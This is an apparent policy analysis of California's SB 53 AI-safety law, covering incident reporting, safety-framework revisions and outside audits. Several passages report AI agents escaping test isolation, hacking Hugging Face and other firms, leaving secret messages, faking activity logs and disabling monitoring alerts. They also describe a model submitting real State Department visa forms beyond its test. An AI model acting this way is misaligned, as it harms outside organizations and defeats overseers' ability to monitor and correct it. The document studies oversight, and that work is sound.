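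The category for catastrophic risks that become real covers only incidents that cause harm on a very large scale. The break-in caused limited financial harm and injured nobody.

OpenAI's models got out of the place where it had tried to keep them, but the loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury, which a computer intrusion rarely causes. A model could escape and break into a dozen companies without meeting the definition. Arnold and Llerena think a reporting law should at least cover model theft and loss of control, even when no harm follows.

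Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm. It covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the first condition. The models bypassed their developer's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which sounds deceptive. But one could also say that they just used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation carried out with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception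 much easier to argue than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

The second condition probably holds too. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED reported when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. An Anthropic experiment that KQED also describes is closer to what the exclusion seems to be for. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then went further than the researcher had asked, so even there it is hard to say where the elicited behavior stopped.

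The increased-risk condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that autonomous hacking ability raises the stakes of whatever a model does, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in with modest losses is far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models evading their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could come about, and the break-in involved both on a small scale. Still, "demonstrates" is a strict standard, and a company that would rather not report can easily conclude that its incident doesn't meet it.

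California officials took the narrow reading. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at an Assembly privacy committee hearing on the attack that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published, so the state answered without the best public evidence on deception. It is unclear whether Cal OES would answer differently today.

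An agency spokesperson defended the limit to Mission Local by saying that the law is not meant to catch all cybersecurity trouble at AI companies. That is reasonable, since AI companies deal with stolen passwords and phishing emails like everyone else, and Cal OES has no use for a report on each one. But the critics were asking about a much rarer case, in which the AI models did the attacking, and a legislature could require reports of that without requiring reports of phishing. Such a requirement would also fit the purpose described to legislators. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly said incident reporting was meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" receive timely attention, but the final definition covers the severe events and leaves out most of the high-risk ones.

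Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. On that view, the legislature wrote the definition for future dangers, and a few years without reports would be normal. This is a coherent defense of SB 53 as a safety law, but it gives little reason to expect that incident reports will soon supply Congress with evidence.

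New York and Illinois adopted the definition before anyone had applied it to a case like this. New York finalized its text in March 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### What each channel revealed

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that in these cases too, the companies' AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover the incidents. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30 OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside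 organizations about misbehavior by its models.

Some cases were more strange than harmful. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them.

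The public did not learn about any of the recent incidents from a state incident report. GovAI, which studies AI governance, reviewed the reporting rules in September. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara writes that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents breached.

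Even if SB 53 had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have filled in the four brief fields of the state's form, and the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymized summary. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a form leaves open, including whether the models lacked safeguards that the public versions have, how soon OpenAI alerted the people affected, and when it planned to resume testing and with what protections.

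OpenAI's account went well beyond those fields. In an August 26 report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It also described new safeguards, including more isolated test environments and extra monitoring. The report was fairly generous for a voluntary disclosure, but OpenAI chose what to include.

In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped its control during testing more than 80 times, but told the public about only 27 cases, according to Xinhua. If those figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents at most. The figures are one side's claim in a lawsuit, and some of the gap could come from counting, since a company might describe several related events as one.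 They are still the closest thing anyone has to a measurement of how much voluntary disclosure misses.

METR and Redwood Research had access inside OpenAI and reported details that the company's first announcement lacked. About 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using, and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organizational failures.

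Legislators would most want to know about those omitted subjects. A list of what the agents did helps other developers protect their test environments, but to decide whether companies need an outside supervisor, Congress would have to learn what OpenAI's managers knew in May and what they did about it.

Investigators who work by invitation also depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI later fired three safety employees, accusing them of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and one of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information". Whether or not they did, the next employee in that job will probably be more careful about what to share. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships"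 with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story.

The Attorney General can investigate without being asked. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. In the November complaint, Bonta accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

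OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the attack. Complaints are selective, and no court has yet tested the claims in this one.

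Even so, the investigation, unlike the reporting law, produced a count of incidents that OpenAI had kept to itself. The claims Xinhua describes rest on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. So the state learned more from a broad consumer protection law, backed by the power to investigate, than from the statute it had written for frontier AI. Members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local.

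Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack does, because the agents were being used for work rather than evaluated. Whether it meets the law's increased-risk condition would still be open to argument. The public has no way to know whether OpenAI reported the discovery to Cal OES, because the law keeps such reports confidential.

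The lawsuit may also make companies less forthcoming. Bonta built part of the case on OpenAI's own publications, and a competitor that published nothing would have given him less to quote. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. To address this, Kara proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give a company some legal protection for early and candid reports. This would probably improve the evidence, but it would also mean going easier on some companies whose failures deserve a penalty, which a state attorney general may not like.

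### What a year without reports would mean

Cal OES does not have to publish a count of the incident reports it receives until its first annual summary in 2027, and the news coverage of the August hearing, the lawsuit and the state's later recommendations does not give one. The agency may have received several reports or none.

If the summary shows no incidents, someone in Congress might well conclude that serious incidents are rare. How strongly the summary supports that conclusion depends almost entirely on what share of incidents companies have to report, as an example with invented numbers can show.

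Suppose that actual incidents average either 10 a year or 1 a year, and that the two rates are equally likely before any data are seen. Suppose also that incidents occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process). If a share *s* of incidents leads to a report, reports average 10*s* a year at the high rate and *s* at the low rate. In a Poisson process with average *m*, the chance of no events is e^(−*m*). By Bayes' rule, the chance of the high rate after a year with no reports is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(9*s*)).

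| Share of incidents reported (invented) | Chance of no reports if the true rate is 10 a year | Chance of no reports if the true rate is 1 a year | Chance of the high rate after a year with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 98% | 46% |
| 25% | 8% | 78% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 45% | 0.07% |

If reporting captures 2% of incidents, a year without reports lowers the probability of the high incident rate only from 50% to about 46%, because there would almost always be no reports at either rate. If reporting captures 80% of incidents, a year without reports lowers that probability to under 0.1%, and Congress could be somewhat less concerned.

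Nobody knows what share of incidents the law captures. If 2% and 80% are equally likely, a year without reports is stronger evidence about the law's coverage than about the rate of AI incidents. It raises the chance that the law captures only 2% of incidents from 50% to 80%, and lowers the chance of the high incident rate to about 36%.

The share of incidents reported to the state depends on the legal definition, whether companies comply, and whether they notice incidents in the first place. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models. If the law covered half of all incidents, and companies noticed 80% of those and reported 90% of what they noticed, only 36% would reach the state. Widening the definition increases only the share of incidents the law covers.

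Real incidents also come in clusters, because one badly secured test can produce many in a few weeks, followed by months with none. Clustering makes a quiet year more likely even when the average is high, so zero reports would be weaker evidence than the table implies.

The figures from the lawsuit suggest that even the high rate in the example is too low. If one company had more than 80 loss-of-control incidents and 2% of them were reportable, it would have sent the state between one and two reports on average, with about a one-in-five chance of sending none.

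### California's response

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law OpenAI had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents and improve cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls *and* compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face, which was already widely known, better than it fits unforeseen incidents. The attack would qualify, but Anthropic's visa application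 incident probably would not, since the model seems to have used a public form, and neither would agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's request also mostly concerned what companies should do in their own labs. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company as wanting the rules to extend beyond reporting to monitoring. Monitoring may well prevent harm, but it adds to what the government knows only if the law also makes companies report what they find.

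Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. This objection is much stronger against continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than against a lower reporting threshold. Filling in a short form costs little, and SB 53 already requires it of every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

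California's legislative session was almost over, and the definition did not change before it ended. Newsom's office at first defended the law. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On September 18 Newsom took a step in that direction and issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The agency had to consider at least four ideas:

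- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits;
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.

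The last item is close to an admission that the definition had missed events the state wanted to know about. But an executive order cannot amend a statute, and Newsom asked only whether such changes would be feasible and effective.

The state published the recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced them as a response to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Three months earlier, a state official had testified that the best known of those incidents fell below the reporting threshold.

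Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. The recommendations would broaden incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and show that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators dropped from SB 53 in 2025.

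A 48-hour deadline would produce reports sooner, but the first ones would contain little detail. Two days after discovering an incident, a company may know little more than that something went wrong. Arnold and Llerena's proposal of a brief notice followed by a fuller report would suit such a deadline. But which events companies must report matters more than how quickly they report them. Under the present definition, a 48-hour deadline would not have produced a report on Hugging Face either.

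GovAI's recommendations go further. Kara wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of the serious ones, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up to ensure companies fix what went wrong. The experience of 2026 best supports the call for investigations, since the most informative accounts of the Hugging Face attack came from people who could examine OpenAI's records. Kara also shows that a duty to notify is not enough. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the attack, but the EU's rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

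The federal government started building its own reporting channel in October. Just after Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its unintended visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials, according to Hoefer. California's reporting system appears to have played no part in these steps.

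Newsom said on December 1 that four state legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations in the 85-page report, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. He planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills pass. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

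California may be slow to change its definition, because new state laws ordinarily take effect the following January, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Faster action requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the budget or emergency powers. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, so companies would spend all of 2027 reporting under the definition that left out the Hugging Face attack. New York might move sooner, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation without waiting for the legislature.

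## Whether published safety frameworks can be trusted and compared

Safety frameworks describe what a company plans to do about catastrophic risk, while incident reports describe failures after they happen. Congress can already read these frameworks, but how much it can learn depends on which companies publish them, whether they are specific enough to compare, and whether companies follow them.

### Who has to publish one

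Under SB 53, each developer must determine for itself whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Transparency reports don't have to state how much computing power went into a model, so outsiders depend on estimates. CSIS used figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, the heavier duties would apply to only two companies.

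The count may well be too low. Anthropic has no model on the list, yet it published a framework to comply with the law. SB 53 also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders can rarely observe. Around fifteen more models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so errors in the estimates could considerably change which companies are covered.

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic is publishing partly out of caution or goodwill and could stop. If Epoch AI is wrong, nobody outside the companies can be sure whether a developer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. This is probably one reason Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found it "unclear" in August 2026 whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance should be easier to judge in New York and Illinois from 2027, because large developers there must file statements and the states will publish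 the developers' names.

### What three companies have published

At least three developers have written frameworks specifically for SB 53. Anthropic was the first major company to set out its plans, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed on December 30. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, its main public framework was the Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

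Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind also revised their general safety frameworks between February and April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the company's new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two documents. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and its newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with the law.

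SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If a promise appears only in a voluntary document, the state might have to rely on the law's ban on misleading statements instead. Companies therefore have a reason to word the legally required framework cautiously and put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary document.

The table compares OpenAI's legal framework with the two versions of xAI's.

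| | xAI (2025), December | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | xAI (2026), June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a public honesty test | Three tiers, described in words, for each of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none for manipulation | Unspecified acceptance criteria with "a margin of security" |
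| **Evaluations** | Names public tests of virology, hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols, hacking and honesty | Tests, attempts by experts to break the model's safeguards, and outside advice, weighed in a "holistic judgment" | Lists kinds of tests but names none; full assessment at least once a year |
| **Internal use** | Review of risks such as evasion of oversight before "extensive rollout" | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that models get around oversight | No separate procedure |
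| **Outside review** | May give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted material | May consult independent evaluators | The section on third-party review is gone |
| **Explaining revisions** | No commitment to publish a list of changes | List of changes with reasons, within 30 days | No commitment to publish a list of changes |

xAI's numbers were hardly demanding. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed the honesty test. But the test, called MASK, is public, so an outsider with access to the model could run it and catch the company breaking its word. The 1-in-20 limit was stricter on paper and harder to check, because xAI measured it with its own internal set of questions. The June version has neither limit, and xAI also dropped the sentence stating that the framework complied with SB 53. For Congress, a weak number is more useful than a reassuring phrase.

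OpenAI's tiers are much more informative than xAI's current text. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third tier if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which is the cautious way to handle uncertain tests. Still, an outsider would find it almost impossible to repeat a judgment based on the totality of the evidence.

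Some of the apparent agreement between OpenAI and xAI is only in the wording. Several passages in xAI's June document match OpenAI's from a month earlier almost word for word. Both documents also borrow terms from the European Union's code of practice, so they may share a source. Both companies write that, before accepting a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI's document contains those tiers. A researcher who only checked whether each framework mentions risk tiers would score the two companies as equal.

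Even real tiers don't share a scale across companies. In Anthropic's compliance framework, the second tier for sabotage and loss of control concerns automated AI research. In OpenAI's, the second tier for loss of control describes a model that works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. If someone in Congress learned that one company's model had reached "Tier 2" and another's had not, they would know very little about which was more dangerous.

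A framework can also describe a safeguard correctly without showing how well it works. OpenAI wrote in May that it runs its models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Less than two months later, its models escaped from such an environment and broke into Hugging Face. The escape doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework, since the company listed the safeguard without guaranteeing that it would hold. But the list would have falsely reassured a reader who wanted to know whether OpenAI could contain its models.

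### How companies change their promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) is the first systematic measurement of how openly companies revise their frameworks. Twelve developers have published frameworks, and Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version, along with anything the companies published to explain their revisions. Only seven had issued more than one labeled version.

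Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu recorded whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document, and also looked for new commitments. A change counted as material if it altered one of six things:

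- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly it binds the company;
- how much the company will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

Zhu then read the company's own explanation of the revision to see what someone who read nothing else would learn. Zhu coded a change as announced if the explanation identified it and its direction, as partially announced if the explanation named the commitment or the group it belongs to but not what happened to it, and as silent if the explanation did not identify it at all. In 2026, for example, Microsoft told readers that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework, without saying that it had moved from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve.

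The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's explanation fails to identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number of partially announced ones, then

- the strict rate is (*S* + *P*) / *M*;
- the lenient rate is *S* / *M*.

Companies published an explanation for eight of the twelve pairs, and the other four are all xAI's. The eight explained pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30%. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

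Some of the changes readers would have missed are important. OpenAI's 2023 framework committed the company to keep enabling external research and government access. The 2025 version replaced this commitment with a narrower, discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes doesn't mention this. Google DeepMind had defined one warning threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the numbers while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

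A long explanation of changes to a safety framework can still be incomplete. In February 2026, Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a detailed explanation of why it was giving up its commitments to pause unilaterally. Yet it did not announce, or only partially announced, 58 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

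Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too lowers that share to just under half. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, added 57 commitments, so Meta had some grounds for calling it more rigorous. But the revision also replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if sufficient safeguards are in place, a change Meta announced. The number of commitments added or weakened is therefore not enough to determine whether the new framework is safer overall.

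Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, they left 70% of weakenings out of their explanations, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies usually gave some hint that they had loosened a group of commitments, but they were less specific about those changes than about strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write these explanations may simply be more interested in what they have added.

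#### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, under Zhu's direction. They made the first pass, repeated it three times and acted as second coders. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu both wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. The coding models also come from one of the companies in the study, which is a little awkward, though Zhu has released the data for others to check.

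Announced changes were hard to distinguish from partially announced ones. The second coders' agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore seems fairly stable, but the lenient rate could easily change again. Both rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

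Six of the twelve revisions came after SB 53 took effect: those by Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, and the South Korean company Naver, and xAI's of June 2026. Among revisions with an explanation, the strict rate was 60% before January 2026 and 67% afterward. These figures provide little evidence of the law's effect. They cover only eight revisions, the Anthropic document is its voluntary policy, and Zhu did not trace changes to the legal frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for SB 53.

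xAI's June revision is a more direct test. SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision, 24 of which weakened or dropped a commitment, and found no published explanation. The statute doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments where the law applies to the whole document. But it is hard to see how removing every numerical threshold could fall short of the legal standard.

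#### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires companies to justify revisions to their safety frameworks. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without revealing what it changed. The EU code has a similar weakness, since it calls for an account of how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

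Developers could comply by publishing a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic already does this for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written explanations omitted or only partly identified two of them.

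Requiring companies to list the changes when they revise a framework would add little work, because software can compare the old and new texts in seconds. The list would reveal no trade secrets, since both texts are already public. A company could still hide an important change among dozens of trivial edits, so Zhu wants the list to identify the material ones. The company would still decide which changes are material, but readers could at least challenge its choices.

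The duty would also need a rule about keeping old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its list of changes briefly describes each revision, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them. According to the list, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June "to better track the threat model of concern". Without a saved copy of the earlier text, readers cannot tell whether that revision made the threshold stricter or looser.

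SB 53 has so far made it illegal for developers to abandon their safety commitments secretly, since they must publish the new text, but it is still fairly easy to do so quietly. When Anthropic announced the framework, it argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later".

### When outsiders accuse a company of breaking its framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. Nolan (2026), who reported the allegation in Fortune, wrote that a violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the claim and told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and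 similar laws.

The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, and OpenAI had explained its reading in the technical document that accompanied the model. A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, so if the wording is ambiguous, it can choose the reading that permits the release. A critic then has to show that this reading is unreasonable, not only that it suits the company.

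Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in instead. As far as public reporting shows, the state has not said whether it accepts OpenAI's reading of the company's own framework, so companies and critics have no official guidance on how strictly California will hold developers to the wording of their frameworks.

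The accusation might also be harder to make today, because OpenAI has since designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. If the Preparedness Framework now contains a stricter promise, breaking it would not necessarily violate the Frontier Governance Framework.

xAI faced a similar accusation before the law applied. As The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the week Newsom signed SB 53, the watchdog AI Lab Watch had found that xAI violated its August 2025 safety policy by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1. Supporters of disclosure can take some encouragement from both cases, in which small outside groups held large companies to published texts. But these groups can only compare one public document with another. If a company publishes a proper framework and a proper transparency report and then behaves differently inside its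 labs, they are unlikely to find out.

### Outside checks

CSIS recounts that Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU code, has insisted that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". Under SB 53 they mostly do, because each developer chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and publishes a summary. The developer must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

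Companies' promises about outside evaluation are heavily qualified. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's scaling policy and Google DeepMind's framework as providing for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as providing for it "when available and feasible". It would be very hard to prove that a company had broken any of these promises.

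#### What an Illinois audit would cover

Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will check "compliance with the requirements" of the section on safety frameworks. An auditor would therefore ask whether the company has a framework that covers the required topics and follows it. That would answer much of Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance, but it would not show that the company's thresholds are sensible. A company with vague promises would also pass more easily than one with precise promises.

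Unannounced revisions would weaken audits further. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text treats every such change as the new baseline. Illinois could reduce this problem by having auditors review changes since the previous year.

California does not yet require independent assessments. It has only SB 813's framework for them and the November proposal to make testing compulsory. The EU code requires outside evaluators, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it can't find qualified experts.

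#### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testing so far has involved sending questions to a model through an external interface. This can show what the model can do, but not whether the company properly monitors its own AI agents or limits what they can access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees.

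METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For a later investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site. They could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

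These two visits were small, but they suggest that access to a company's systems produces evidence that no published framework contains. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

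Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. A company could easily drop a promise made only in public remarks. If the company put the promise in its SB 53 framework, breaking it would violate state law, and withdrawing it would require a published justification.

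#### Confidentiality, cost and scarce auditors

Developers have understandable objections to letting outside evaluators work on site. An evaluator may see trade secrets by accident and might later work for a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, separating them from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, vetting them, and making them wait before joining a rival. Government inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, so the problem seems manageable. AI companies face unusual risk, though, because a single stolen file of model weights can contain most of a model's value.

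Companies also worry that evaluators will discover something that damages their reputation or exposes them to lawsuits. Agreed procedures for publication and redaction can make this risk more predictable. But anyone who wants evidence about AI safety wants evaluators mainly because they might find such problems, so the procedures can't remove the risk without defeating the purpose of the assessment.

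The assessments take staff time, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose standard contracts and dedicated company contacts to reduce the burden. The cost of a few evaluators is unlikely to be decisive for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A more plausible worry is that the assessments could delay a release if the engineers preparing it also have to answer evaluators' questions.

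The shortage of qualified auditors is probably the hardest problem. METR took part in both of the first two embedded assessments, and even a three-week visit covered only part of one company's monitoring. Illinois will need teams for every large developer each year. If only a few organizations can do the work, companies may wait for them or turn to less capable auditors, and an evaluator who depends on a handful of clients may hesitate to offend them. Illinois has at least given evaluators until 2028 to hire and train people. The shortage is a good reason to start with a narrow audit but a weak reason to require no audit, because few people will train as auditors without demand for audits.

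#### Employees

Staff can often tell whether a company follows its framework long before an auditor can. CSIS says AI safety researchers commonly regard whistleblower protections as highly effective and cheap, and it considers the removal of these protections from New York's law a missed opportunity.

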